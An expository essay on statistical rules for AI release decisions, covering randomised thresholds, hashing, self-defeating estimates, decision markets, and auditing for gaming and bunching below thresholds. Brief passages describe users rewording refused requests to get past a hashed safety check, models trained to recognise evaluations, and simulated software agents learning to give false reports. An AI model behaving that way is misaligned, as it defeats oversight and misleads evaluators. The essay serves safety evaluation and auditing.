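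Rare harms can also be checked with fewer tests. *Improved Replicable Boosting with Majority-of-Majorities* (Larsen, Mathiasen and Svendsen, 2025) describes a replicable check of whether a rate is at most half of some value z or at least twice z. Between those limits, either answer is acceptable, but evaluators with the same seed must still usually agree. The number of tests grows as 1/(ρ²z), compared with 1/(ρ²z²) for the earlier general-purpose method. When z is 1%, that is a hundredfold reduction, ignoring constants. The drawback is a wide grey zone, from 0.5% to 2%.

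The chance of a disagreement also grows with the number of rules. If an evaluator applies 20 rules to a model, each with an independent 5% chance of giving a different verdict on a repeat, there is a 64% chance that at least one verdict will change. To keep that chance fixed as rules are added, each rule has to become more replicable. *Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with fewer test answers by designing the rules together. Suppose an evaluator grades every answer for ten kinds of harm, and a replicable verdict on one kind takes n answers. Ten separately designed rules would need about 100n answers, and a joint design about 10n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The joint design works by making the disagreements coincide, so that a repeat tends to change several verdicts or none.

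This saving requires the evaluator to know all the questions at the start. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when each question can depend on earlier answers, the cost must grow as quickly as it does for separate rules. Successive model releases resemble the second case more closely, because what a developer builds next depends partly on what it was able to release before.

*List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (2023) shows that evaluators who don't share a seed can almost always limit their published estimates to two possible values. Suppose each evaluator estimates a failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points and rounds it to the nearest 0.1. If the true rate is 0.93%, each will almost always publish 0.9% or 1.0%. No method can guarantee a single value, because some true rates will always lie close to a boundary between rounded values. If release requires an estimate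 below 1%, the two values in this example lead to opposite decisions.

When a method estimates d separate rates, the shortest list of possible answers it can guarantee has d + 1 entries. Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Price of List Replicability* that guaranteeing a list this short multiplies the total number of tests by about d, up to logarithmic factors. Estimating the rates of ten kinds of failure this way therefore takes about ten times as many tests as estimating them without requiring agreement.

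The random seed can be short. According to *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (2025), once a rule has enough shared random bits for evaluators to agree more than half the time, reducing disagreement to ρ takes only about log₂(1/ρ) more bits. Reducing it from 10% to 1% takes three or four more. A developer can publish a seed this short in a footnote, but an outsider will also want proof that it was drawn fairly.

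### Replacing the draw with a hash

An automated check that randomises every request would have to store a seed for each one, and would treat the same request differently on different days. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, studied ways to remove this randomness while keeping the rule's overall behaviour. One way is to replace the random draw with a hash, a function that turns the features of a case into a number that looks random but never changes for that case. If the release probability for a request is 0.6, the system always answers it if its hash is 0.31 and never answers it if its hash is 0.74.

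Hashing makes each decision reproducible from the request, the rule and a single hash key. It also makes the total number of answers predictable. If 10,000 different requests each have a release probability of one half, the system will answer about 5,000 of them, rarely more than 100 above or below. If all 10,000 shared a single random threshold, the system would answer all of them or none.

Hashing's weakness is that it can treat similar cases differently. "Which acid removes rust?" and "What acid takes off rust?" may both have a release probability of 0.6, but their hashes are unrelated, so the system answers one and refuses the other 48% of the time. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, show that this can happen throughout a data set. They construct arbitrarily large sets of nearly identical cases with release probabilities close to one half. Hashing treats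 any two of these cases differently about half the time, as often as if it flipped a separate coin for each.

They also prove that a single random threshold preserves fairness as well as any method can. Two cases with release probabilities of 0.60 and 0.61 get different decisions in only 1% of draws. The disadvantage, as in the example of 10,000 requests, is that a single unlucky draw affects everyone.

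As a compromise, Wu and colleagues use a locality-sensitive hash, which usually gives similar inputs the same number. Requests about rust would then mostly share one threshold, and requests about tax law another. They prove that similar cases are treated almost as equally as under the original randomised rule, and that totals stay close to their intended values. The method requires the designer to define what counts as similar, and some measures of similarity have no such hash.

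### Retrying, rewording and aiming at the threshold

The choice between these methods also affects how easily people can game a rule. If every attempt gets a fresh draw, a user who is refused can ask again. Wu and colleagues note that a randomised classifier that is right 99% of the time on a given case will probably err within a few hundred attempts.

With a hash, an exact repeat of a request gets the same number, but each new wording gets a new one. Someone whose request has a release probability of 0.2 can expect to succeed after about five rewordings. Under a single shared threshold, rewording helps only if it lowers the risk estimate. A locality-sensitive hash offers protection between these two, because similar wordings usually get the same number and the user has to change the request more to get a new one. In every case the key or threshold has to stay secret, or the user can work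 out in advance which requests will pass.

Developers can game rules too. If a developer knows that the threshold is 1%, it can adjust a model until its estimate is 0.99% and then stop. If an independent evaluator instead draws the threshold uniformly from 0.5% to 1.5% after the developer submits the model, each reduction of 0.1 points in the estimate within that range raises the chance of release by ten percentage points, so the developer has no single number to aim at. However, this rewards a lower estimate equally whether the developer made the model safer or trained it to recognise the test.

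Repeated draws would undo the advantage of randomising. A model with a risk estimate of 1.4% has a 10% chance of release in one draw, but a 65% chance of being released at least once in ten draws. Each model should therefore get one draw, and a lightly modified version should face the same threshold as the original. If a model is then withheld at 1.2%, the developer learns that the threshold is no higher than 1.2%, which is much less than learning the exact threshold.

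The adaptive method of saving tests creates a conflict here because someone must know the threshold while testing is still under way. If that person works for the developer, the developer can again aim for the threshold.

### Deciding by lot

People often accept a lottery when there isn't enough of something for everyone and nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else. Some release decisions are like this. A developer may have 300 equally trustworthy organisations applying for access to a restricted model, but only enough staff to supervise 100. Or a chatbot may have a running risk budget that covers only 500 of the 1,000 equally risky requests it receives that day. A lottery gives each user the same chance, whereas answering requests in order of arrival favours whoever asks early, including anyone who automates their requests.

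Most release decisions involve no such scarcity, so equal treatment is possible and equal chances are a poor substitute for it. If two pupils ask the same homework question, a system can answer both or refuse both, and any single threshold will give them the same result. Flipping a separate coin for each pupil would give them equal chances, but it could also lead the system to answer one and refuse the other, with no reason for the difference except the coin flips.

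A lottery among applicants can also be unfair to people outside it. The victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen never applied for access to a model. They are affected by the total risk from all the releases, not by how fairly the developer chose among the applicants. A lottery can help divide a fixed amount of risk among those who want to benefit from it, but it can't justify imposing that much risk in the first place.

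### When the harm is catastrophic

Suppose that a developer estimates a 1.4% risk of catastrophe, randomly draws a threshold of 1.45%, releases the model, and the catastrophe happens. If an inquiry asks why the developer released the model, the developer can point to the published rule and the recorded seed, and an auditor can confirm that the developer followed the rule exactly. But with the same evidence and a draw of 1.35%, the developer would have withheld the model. The model was released instead of withheld because of the random draw, not because of anything about the model, its benefits or its risks.

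Luck already decides such cases under a fixed threshold, as a defender of randomising can point out, because a model close to the threshold can pass one test and fail the next. But a failed prompt is evidence about the model, unlike a randomly drawn number. A developer can also reduce sampling error by testing more, and has good reason to, whereas the spread of a random threshold is variation the developer adds by choice.

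A better answer is to defend the whole range of thresholds instead of the draw. If a 1.5% risk would have been acceptable for this model, releasing it at 1.4% was permissible, and so was withholding it. The draw only chose between two options the developer could have defended. If 1% was the most anyone could justify, a range up to 1.5% was wrong, even if the draw had come out lower and no harm had followed.

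This suggests that where the harm is severe, a developer should use a random threshold only if the highest threshold that can be drawn is itself an acceptable limit. If the limit is 1%, the developer could draw a threshold between 0.5% and 1%. The draw then adds a safety margin of varying size, and the decision is never more lenient than the limit allows.

This condition halves the width of the range, so two estimates 0.1 points apart now lead to different decisions up to 20% of the time, and getting back to 10% takes about four times as many tests. The developer also withholds more models that would have been good to release. A model with an estimate of 0.9% has only a 20% chance of release, down from 60%. The coin flip at the boundary involves the same choice on a smaller scale. A developer who can't defend releasing a model after 2 failures in 50 should skip the flip, withhold the model,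 and accept a 3.4% error rate instead of 5%.

### A decision made once

Several arguments for randomising depend on having many cases. Hashing keeps totals steady across many decisions, which is irrelevant to a single model. A lottery needs more than one claimant. Noise protects against small calibration errors by reducing the average loss over many cases. Random releases provide information about cases a developer would otherwise withhold, but collecting it also takes many comparable cases.

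When a coin decides cases at the boundary, the rule's 5% guarantee holds for a single evaluation as long as nobody has seen the results. Once the developer knows that there were 2 failures, a coin that comes up "release" adds no evidence about the model. The guarantee is still a reason to have adopted the rule, but it gives the developer no new reason to think this model is safe. The same is true of any randomised rule, and it matters more when no later decisions will average out a bad draw.

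Agreement between evaluators can still matter for a single model, because a regulator and a developer may both test it, and contradictory verdicts could end up in court. But sharing a seed only makes evaluators with similar estimates likely to reach the same verdict. If the regulator estimates a risk of 0.9% and the developer 0.95%, an outsider learns more from those estimates than from two verdicts of "release". The shared draw therefore adds little information when both sides publish their estimates. It is more useful when they publish only verdicts, since outsiders may otherwise mistake sampling error for dishonesty.

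Resistance to gaming is the benefit of randomising that holds up best without a long series of decisions, because it comes entirely from the developer's uncertainty before the draw. A developer preparing one model for one evaluation still has to decide how far to reduce the risk, and not knowing the threshold discourages it from stopping at 0.99%. This benefit doesn't strictly require chance, since an evaluator could choose a threshold for good reasons and keep it secret until the developer submits the model. However, the developer would then have to trust that the evaluator didn't choose it with this particular model in mind.

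To get that benefit, the developer must also be willing to accept the result. Suppose the published range is 0.5% to 1.5%, the estimate is 1.3% and the draw is 1.4%, so the rule allows release, but the board decides that 1.3% is too risky. The board may be right, but if it would always overrule a release above 1%, the company has an unpublished limit of 1%, and an outsider who sees the model withheld can't tell whether the draw or the board was the reason.

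## When the risk depends on the decision

The rules described so far compare an estimate with a threshold as if the decision left the risk unchanged. But withholding a model makes harm less likely, so the overall probability of harm depends on the decision. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a specified harm has a 3% probability over the next year if the developer releases a model and a 0.1% probability if it doesn't, because the same harm can happen in other ways. If the estimate of the overall risk is below 1%, the developer releases the model and the risk is 3%. If the estimate is 1% or more, the developer withholds the model and the risk is 0.1%. So no estimate of the overall risk can be accurate if the developer follows the rule.

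### Self-defeating estimates

A developer can run into this problem just by asking a panel of forecasters how likely the harm is. Suppose the forecasters think there is a 30% chance of release, and that the risk is 3% if the model is released and 0.1% if it isn't. Their answer is 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.97%, which is correct given what they know. The developer sees that 0.97% is below the threshold, releases the model, and takes on a risk of 3%.

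Randomising can restore consistency. If the rule releases with probability q when the estimate is exactly 1%, that estimate is accurate when

q × 3% + (1 − q) × 0.1% = 1%,

which gives q = 0.9/2.9, or about 0.31. The smooth rule described earlier, with a range from 0.5% to 1.5%, works too. Its consistent estimate is about 1.14%, with a 36% chance of release. Any rule whose release probability changes continuously with the estimate has at least one consistent estimate, whereas a threshold rule can jump over it.

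Consistency doesn't make the release acceptable, though. When the coin comes up "release", the model's risk is 3%, three times the threshold. The 1% figure is an average over releasing and withholding, and the risk after the decision is never 1%.

If release lowers the risk, two different estimates can each be consistent with the decision they lead to. Suppose a model helps defenders find security flaws, so that a major attack has a 0.5% probability if the developer releases it and 3% if not. A developer who estimates 0.5% releases the model, one who estimates 3% withholds it, and both are right about the risk. The second developer's forecasts could be perfectly calibrated for years while every decision raised the risk of an attack.

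Bengio and colleagues build this kind of consistency into their proposed AI predictor. If Q is the predictor's estimate for a question, a published value q must satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where y is the event, x is the context, and "do" means that someone brings about the publication instead of merely observing it. The predictor must still endorse q after allowing for the effects of publishing it. A price forecast, for example, has to take account of how traders will react to it.

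Such an equation may have many solutions. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, if the published probability that an object will move right is anywhere between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual probability. Because choosing a forecast also sets the probability, they require explicit, audited criteria for the choice, such as preferring the solution with the lower predicted harm. If there is no solution, the system can publish the value that comes closest. In the example with risks of 3% and 0.1%, that value is 1%, which leads to withholding. The decision is sensible, but the published estimate is ten times the actual risk.

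### Estimating the risk of release

The usual remedy is to estimate the risk conditional on release. The statement "If we release this model, the probability of harm is 3%" stays true even if the developer reads it and withholds the model, so a threshold rule can use the estimate without contradiction.

The developer may also need to estimate the risk if it withholds release, as in the log-odds check. A 1% threshold applied only to the risk given release would block a release that cut the risk from 5% without it to 3% with it.

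A risk estimate "conditional on release" can mean the risk given the news that a release happened, or the effect of the release itself. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay about using betting markets to choose policies, illustrates the difference with a no-fly zone that could draw the United States into war with Russia. If President Trump declared one, bettors would worry about the no-fly zone itself, but they would also infer that he was in a mood to take other risks. Their estimate of the chance of nuclear war given the declaration would therefore include more than the declaration's own effect.

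A developer's choice to release a model is evidence about the model's risk in the same way. Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound, with a 1% risk after release, or flawed, with a 5% risk. Releasing it without further tests carries a 3% risk. But if private tests lead the developer to release 90% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones, the risk among released models is only 1.4%. An outsider who learns of the release should therefore estimate 1.4%, while a developer deciding whether to skip the tests should use 3%. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction by treating publication as an intervention, which may change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past.

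### Withheld cases go unchecked

A drawback of estimating risk conditional on release is that the developer sees outcomes only for the answers it releases. Suppose a safety check estimates a 3% risk for each of 1,000 requests and withholds every answer. The developer's records would look the same whether releasing those answers would have caused harm in 0.2% of cases or 20%. Overestimates can therefore go uncorrected indefinitely, whereas the harms that follow release eventually expose underestimates.

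Bail decisions are the best-documented example. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on defendants whom judges had released, and asked whether it could make better release decisions than the judges.

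The study used differences between judges. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote it, later wrote that judges vary widely in how they treat the same type of defendant. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80, without having to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. In the New York data, the algorithm did better.

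In the study's best-known results, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant missing a court date, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. To get these figures, the researchers had to predict how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, using released defendants with similar records as a guide. The comparison between judges can't confirm those predictions, because it tests only rules stricter than the most lenient judges.

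The main objection is that judges see things the records leave out. If a judge jails someone for making a threat in court, an estimate based on released defendants with the same record will understate that person's risk. Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several and reported that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) tested the judges under weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes. This supports the claim that judges err, but not the exact size of the gains from using the algorithm.

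Such comparisons also have to hold the release rate fixed. A judge who overrides an algorithm only by jailing more people will see less misconduct, even if the judge predicts it no better than the algorithm does. The same missing outcomes are a problem for tests of racial bias, because these tests compare how often courts release people of equal risk, and nobody observes the risk of those in jail.

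Better predictions may not lead to better decisions either. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined a Kentucky law that required judges to consider risk scores. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. Kentucky used a different tool, so its results don't refute the New York estimates, but those estimates depend on someone following the algorithm.

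### Reweighting the outcomes of random releases

The bail researchers depended on judges who happened to disagree. A developer can create the same kind of evidence deliberately by releasing some cases at random and recording the probability of release for each. If a case had a 5% chance of release, its outcome counts as 20 cases, to stand in for the similar ones that the developer withheld. The estimated number of harms if the developer had released everything is

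Σ y_i / d_i,

where the sum covers the released cases, y_i is 1 if case i led to harm and 0 otherwise, and d_i is its probability of release. The estimate is right on average because each case enters the sum with probability d_i and has a weight of 1/d_i.

In the example of 10,000 chatbot requests, answering all 1,000 risky ones would lead to 81 harms. If the system instead answers each with a probability of 5%, about four harms will occur, and the reweighted estimate will be about 80, with a typical error of about 40. At a release probability of 1%, each harm counts as 100, but there is a 44% chance that no harm occurs and the estimate is zero. At a release probability of zero, the method doesn't work.

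### Paying for honest forecasts

Missing outcomes also weaken an evaluator's reasons to be honest. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment, and it is strictly proper if only an honest forecast maximises the expected payment. Suppose an evaluator pays a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, but pays nothing if the developer withholds the model. An evaluator who believes the risk is 0.9% and reports it honestly has an expected penalty of about 0.009 units. The evaluator can avoid the penalty by reporting 1% to get the model withheld.

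Rewards can also distort forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows this with the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The company runs a decision market, in which experts forecast the result of each option and earn rewards for improving on the previous forecast. The company then picks the option that looks best and cancels the bets on the other.

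Under the current forecasts, solar has a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind has a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both chances honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert reports solar's chance honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse option, and the expert's expected reward for correcting the solar forecast is 2/9.

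Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this in a decision market if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) connects their result to self-defeating estimates. Forecasts conditional on each action stop the decision from making the forecast false, but they let the forecaster influence the decision.

Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), proving that strict incentives for honesty are possible if and only if every action has a positive probability, whatever the final forecasts. The condition is necessary because two experts might disagree only about the effects of an action that the decision-maker will certainly not take. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both, so they can't both have a strict incentive to report their own belief instead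 of the other's.

If every action has a positive probability, the developer can divide an ordinary strictly proper score by the probability of the action it took. An evaluator whose forecast concerns an action with a 5% probability gets 20 times the usual score if the developer takes it, and nothing for that forecast otherwise. The expected payment then doesn't depend on the final probabilities, so the evaluator gains nothing by steering the decision. The estimate of harms uses the same weighting and has the same weakness. As the probability of an action approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit.

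The guarantee also covers only experts who are indifferent to financial risk, consider one forecast at a time and have no other stake in the decision. A developer's own staff usually have such a stake. Manipulation can occur even without one. In the simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), most software agents learned to report honestly under a rule that always chose the action that looked best, but some learned to manipulate it with false reports, much as Othman and Sandholm had predicted. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

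### Limited trials for catastrophic risks

If every action must have a positive probability, the developer will sometimes release a model it believes to be dangerous. A few extra bad answers from a homework app may be acceptable in exchange for better estimates, but a catastrophe is far too much harm to risk for the little the developer would learn. Suppose a model has a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rule releases it with a probability of 1%. Each such decision carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe and provides at most one outcome. If the developer releases the model and nothing happens, the odds that its risk was 10% rather than 1% fall by only about 9%. Even a perfectly designed payment to the forecaster does nothing for the people who would bear the harm.

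As a substitute, a developer can send a random 5% of withheld answers to trained reviewers, without releasing them to users, and reweight the reviewers' verdicts in the same way. This works when the harm is in the answer itself, such as when it breaks a policy on violence. It doesn't show what a user would have done with the answer.

For whole models, a developer can give access to a random selection of vetted applicants, watch for misuse and keep the ability to suspend access. But vetted customers are less likely than the public to include attackers, so a trial with no observed misuse is only weak evidence that public release would be safe. If even vetted access could lead to a catastrophe, the trial has to take place in a closed test environment.

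*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy for the outcome and using them to choose an action without randomising. For a release decision, the proxy could be how often attacks on a model succeed in a closed environment. A developer could have an independent team attack every candidate model, including those it later withholds, and pay evaluators for predicting the success rate accurately. Every forecast could then be scored. But the evaluators would be paid for predicting the test result, not the harm, so the developer would still need evidence that the two are related.

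The developer could also ask a single expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast. Chen and colleagues (2014) show that payments can make it profitable for the expert to recommend the option the decision-maker would prefer, with no need to randomise. The developer then learns only "release" or "withhold", so an outsider has no risk estimate to examine.

### What past outcomes cannot certify

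Even complete records of past cases can't guarantee that the next ones will be safe. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves this for banks that automatically approve some payments, block others and send the rest to analysts. A bank may not learn for weeks whether a payment was fraudulent.

The theorem concerns a bank that approves some current payments automatically, using everything it has observed so far. If nothing restricts the outcomes it hasn't yet seen, its data are compatible both with none of the payments it is now approving being fraudulent and with all of them being fraudulent. The bank has the same data and makes the same decision in both cases, so no certificate based on those data can guarantee that the current risk is below any limit short of 100%. Likewise, a year of harmless chatbot answers is logically compatible with every answer being harmful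 tomorrow.

Deng restores a guarantee with two additions. Investigators check a random sample of payments, with known probabilities, and the bank declares in advance how fast the risk could be rising. It can then automate approvals if

U + L × (average age of the evidence) ≤ α,

where U is an upper confidence limit on the past risk, L is the largest allowed rise per period and α is the risk limit. In one example, investigators found 85 frauds in 6,643 checks that were on average 15 days old. The upper limit on the past risk was 1.906%, just below the 2% limit. If the risk could have been rising by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the bank could not have automated those approvals.

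Old evidence also increases the number of checks needed. With a 1% limit, 95% confidence requires 299 clean checks with no allowance for change and 598 if the allowance uses up half the limit. If the allowance uses up the whole limit, no number of checks is enough.

Deng tested the method with simulated checks on three sets of past transactions and one set of synthetic account applications. The table shows the average share of cases that the method allowed a bank to automate. The allowed rise is a percentage of the risk limit per period.

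| Data (length of a period) | No rise | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (day) | 84.4% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Card payments (hour) | 67.4% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Cryptocurrency transfers (data set's own time step) | 81.3% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 0% |
| Account applications (month) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Deng had specified beforehand that automation of the account applications should stop when the allowed rise reached 10%, but it continued. The evidence for those applications was recent and well within the limit, so the allowance took up little of the margin below it. No single value of L therefore suits every application.

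The guarantee depends heavily on choosing L well. In a simulation where the current risk was slightly above the limit, declaring no rise when there was one led to wrongful automation in up to 99.96% of trials. Declaring half the true rise reduced this to 60.6%, and declaring the full rise reduced it to 4.1%. Overstating the rise by half almost eliminated wrongful automation but cut the average chance of automating a safe action from 29.5% to 1.2%.

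Past data were little help in setting L. Deng used earlier transactions to calculate how much the risk might rise from one period to the next, but there were too few checks, so the typical upper limits were 8 to 16 times the permitted risk. A chatbot developer would face the same difficulty in estimating how quickly users might discover new ways to misuse its model.

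## What an auditor can infer from estimates and decisions

An auditor can predict a developer's decision from its risk estimate if the developer has published its decision rule. For example, if the rule is to release whenever the estimated risk is below 1%, an auditor who sees an estimate of 0.9% can predict a release. Without a published rule, that estimate is consistent with either decision, because the threshold could be 0.5% or 5%.

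A correct prediction of a release decision doesn't show that the developer followed the rule. Suppose a company's board releases every model that customers have already paid for, without looking at the risk estimate. If the next three estimates are 0.4%, 0.7% and 0.9%, the board releases all three models, just as a developer following the rule would. Their decisions would differ only at an estimate of 1% or more. An auditor therefore learns most from cases in which the rule forbids a release the developer wants to make, and a developer whose estimates are all below 1% provides no such cases.

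### Locating an unpublished threshold

An auditor who also sees the decisions can work backwards to the threshold. A release means that the threshold is above the estimate, and a refusal means that it is at or below the estimate. Suppose a developer released models with estimates of 0.4% and 0.7% and withheld models with estimates of 1.2% and 2%. If it used a single threshold t, then

0.7% < t ≤ 1.2%.

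The release at 0.4% and the refusal at 2% add no further information. An auditor can infer very little from one decision alone. For example, the release at 0.7% is consistent with any threshold above 0.7%, and with a developer who releases everything.

The four decisions are also weak evidence that the developer has a threshold. If it had tossed a fair coin for each model, there would still have been a 5 in 16 chance that the decisions fitted some threshold.

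A further release at 1.5% rules out any single threshold, because the threshold would have to be above 1.5% and no higher than 1.2%. The developer may have overridden its rule, raised the threshold between decisions, or used a randomised rule, but the release doesn't show which. The developer may also have a looser threshold for vetted customers than for the public, which the auditor can check by sorting the decisions by form of access. If the developer had published a threshold of 1%, the auditor could have identified the release at 1.5% as a violation without the other four decisions.

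Automated checks are easier to study because the auditor can submit requests. If each new request has an estimate halfway between the highest one released and the lowest one withheld, it halves the range, so nine more requests would narrow the range above from 0.5 percentage points to less than 0.001. Users of OpenAI's moderation model, who see scores and flags but no thresholds, could try the same method. In practice, finding a request with the right estimate takes many attempts, and the estimate may change from one run to the next.

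### Counting the results of random draws

No single decision can refute a stated release probability strictly between 0 and 1, because the rule allows both outcomes. Many decisions together can. Suppose a safety check states a release probability of 0.3 for each of 20 requests and releases 12 answers, when the expected number is 6. If the check made a separate draw for each request, the probability of at least 12 releases is

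Pr(K ≥ 12) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20 − k) ≈ 0.5%,

where the sum runs from k = 12 to 20. This is good evidence against the stated probability, though a regulator who audits 1,000 honest services in this way should expect about five results as extreme.

If the stated probabilities d_i differ between cases, the auditor compares the number of releases with the sum of the d_i. The variance of the number of releases is the sum of d_i(1 − d_i). Both calculations assume a separate random draw for each request. If one random threshold covers all 20 requests and they have the same estimate, the check releases all 20 answers with probability 0.3, so even 20 releases would not prove that the check departed from its stated probability.

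An auditor who repeats the test after every new case, and stops at the first significant result, will accuse honest developers too often. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, provide a test that avoids this. For a stated probability p, and k releases in n cases, one version calculates

O_n = B(k + 1, n − k + 1) / (p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)),

where B is the beta function. O_n is the odds against the stated probability, compared with the alternative that the true one could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. If the auditor rejects the stated probability as soon as O_n reaches 20, the chance of ever rejecting a true one is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. For 12 releases in 20 cases, O_n is about 12, so the auditor has to keep watching. If the next decision is also a release, it rises to about 24.

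In a simulation with three possible outcomes, Lindon and Malek tested stated probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50% when the true ones were 10%, 30% and 60%. The test rejected the stated values after 144 cases. Companies use such tests to find faults in the software that assigns users to experiments. One fault researchers have found was an incorrect hashing algorithm. A developer that fails the test may therefore have a bug rather than a policy of overriding its draws.

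A developer can also pass the test and still choose the outcomes it cares about. Suppose it releases the answers to its six best customers and withholds the other 14, which exactly matches the expected total of 6 releases. An auditor who had named those six customers beforehand could calculate that six random releases would have a 1 in 38,760 chance of going to exactly that group. An auditor with no prior suspicion to test has only the total, because a search through all possible groups afterwards would always find some that look favoured.

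An auditor who checks only the total number of releases can miss a few overrides, because the total also varies by chance. With 1,000 requests and a release probability of 0.3, a test at the 5% level accepts anything from 272 to 328 releases. A developer who draws each decision honestly and then turns ten refusals into releases fails the test about one time in ten, compared with one in twenty for a developer who overrides nothing. If the developer also turns ten releases into refusals, the total doesn't change.

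An auditor who is given the seeds can recompute every decision and find these overrides. This works only if the developer could not choose the draws.

### Estimates bunched below a threshold

A developer with a threshold of 1% has a reason to produce estimates of 0.99%. If developers often act on it, there will be too many estimates just below 1% and too few just above. Economists look for the same pattern, called bunching, in reported incomes near tax bracket boundaries and in the speeds police officers write on tickets.

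The simplest test for bunching counts the cases in a narrow window on each side of the threshold. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) applies it to a result of 53 out of 100 cases on one side. If each case were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about 62% of the time, so the result is no evidence of bunching. At the usual 5% level, an auditor would need at least 61 of the 100 cases on one side.

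Honest estimates may not divide equally, however. If most models are much safer than the threshold requires, there will be more estimates at 0.95% than at 1.05% without any manipulation. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, allows for this by looking for a sudden jump. The test draws a fine histogram of the estimates, fits a smooth curve to it separately on each side of the threshold, and compares the heights f− and f+ at which the two curves meet the threshold from below and above. The standard error of ln f+ − ln f− is approximately

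√[ (24/5) × (1/f+ + 1/f−) / (nh) ],

where n is the number of cases and h is the width of the window on each side. Only cases near the threshold count, since nh multiplied by the height of a curve is roughly the number of cases in that window.

Suppose estimates just below 1% are one and a half times as common as those just above. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an auditor using McCrary's test needs nearly 500 cases in the window on each side of the threshold. With the simple count, the auditor needs only about 200 in total, but must make the stronger assumption that honest estimates divide equally between the two sides. A developer with four releases a year would need 50 years to provide those 200 cases, even if every estimate were close to the threshold.

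McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote in the United States. He found no sign of a jump at the point where the Democratic candidate wins in elections to the House of Representatives, where no one controls the exact count. But he found strong evidence of a jump in votes by the representatives themselves, who can make deals and see how their colleagues voted.

The test can miss manipulation that goes in both directions. In McCrary's example, teachers lower the marks of some students who barely passed, to send them to summer school, and raise the marks of others who barely failed, to keep them out of it. The histogram stays smooth because the two groups are equal in number. A developer could likewise lower the risk estimates for models it wants to sell and raise them for models it wants an excuse to drop. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) shows that the test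 is valid only under a further condition, such as manipulation in only one direction.

According to *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016), if an auditor assumes only that honest values have a smooth distribution, the usual kinds of test can detect a real spike at a single value no more often than they raise false alarms. This is because a smooth distribution can have a peak so narrow that no finite sample can distinguish it from a spike. The auditor therefore has to assume some limit on how sharply the number of honest estimates can change from one value to the next.

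Rounding also creates spikes. A test with 2,000 prompts can produce only multiples of 0.05%, and report writers like round numbers. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) deals with this problem in Colombian public procurement, where contracts above certain values must go through stricter procedures. About 28% of the contracts in the sample were for exact multiples of a million pesos. But the legal thresholds differ between public bodies and from year to year, so a spike caused by a threshold should move with it, while one caused by rounding should stay where it is. An auditor could make the same comparison if a developer had a 1% threshold for one harm and a 0.7% threshold for another.

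Chinese cities that reported their own air pollution are a closer parallel to a developer that estimates its own risk. The government evaluated city officials partly by the number of "blue-sky days", on which a pollution index stayed within a limit of 100. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) examined daily figures from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. In about half of them, the distribution of reported levels of PM10, a form of particle pollution, jumped at the cut-off. The distributions for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined whether a day counted as blue, had no such jump. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* analysed 37 large cities and found that the jump at 100 grew after 2003, when a national award began to depend on the number of blue-sky days.

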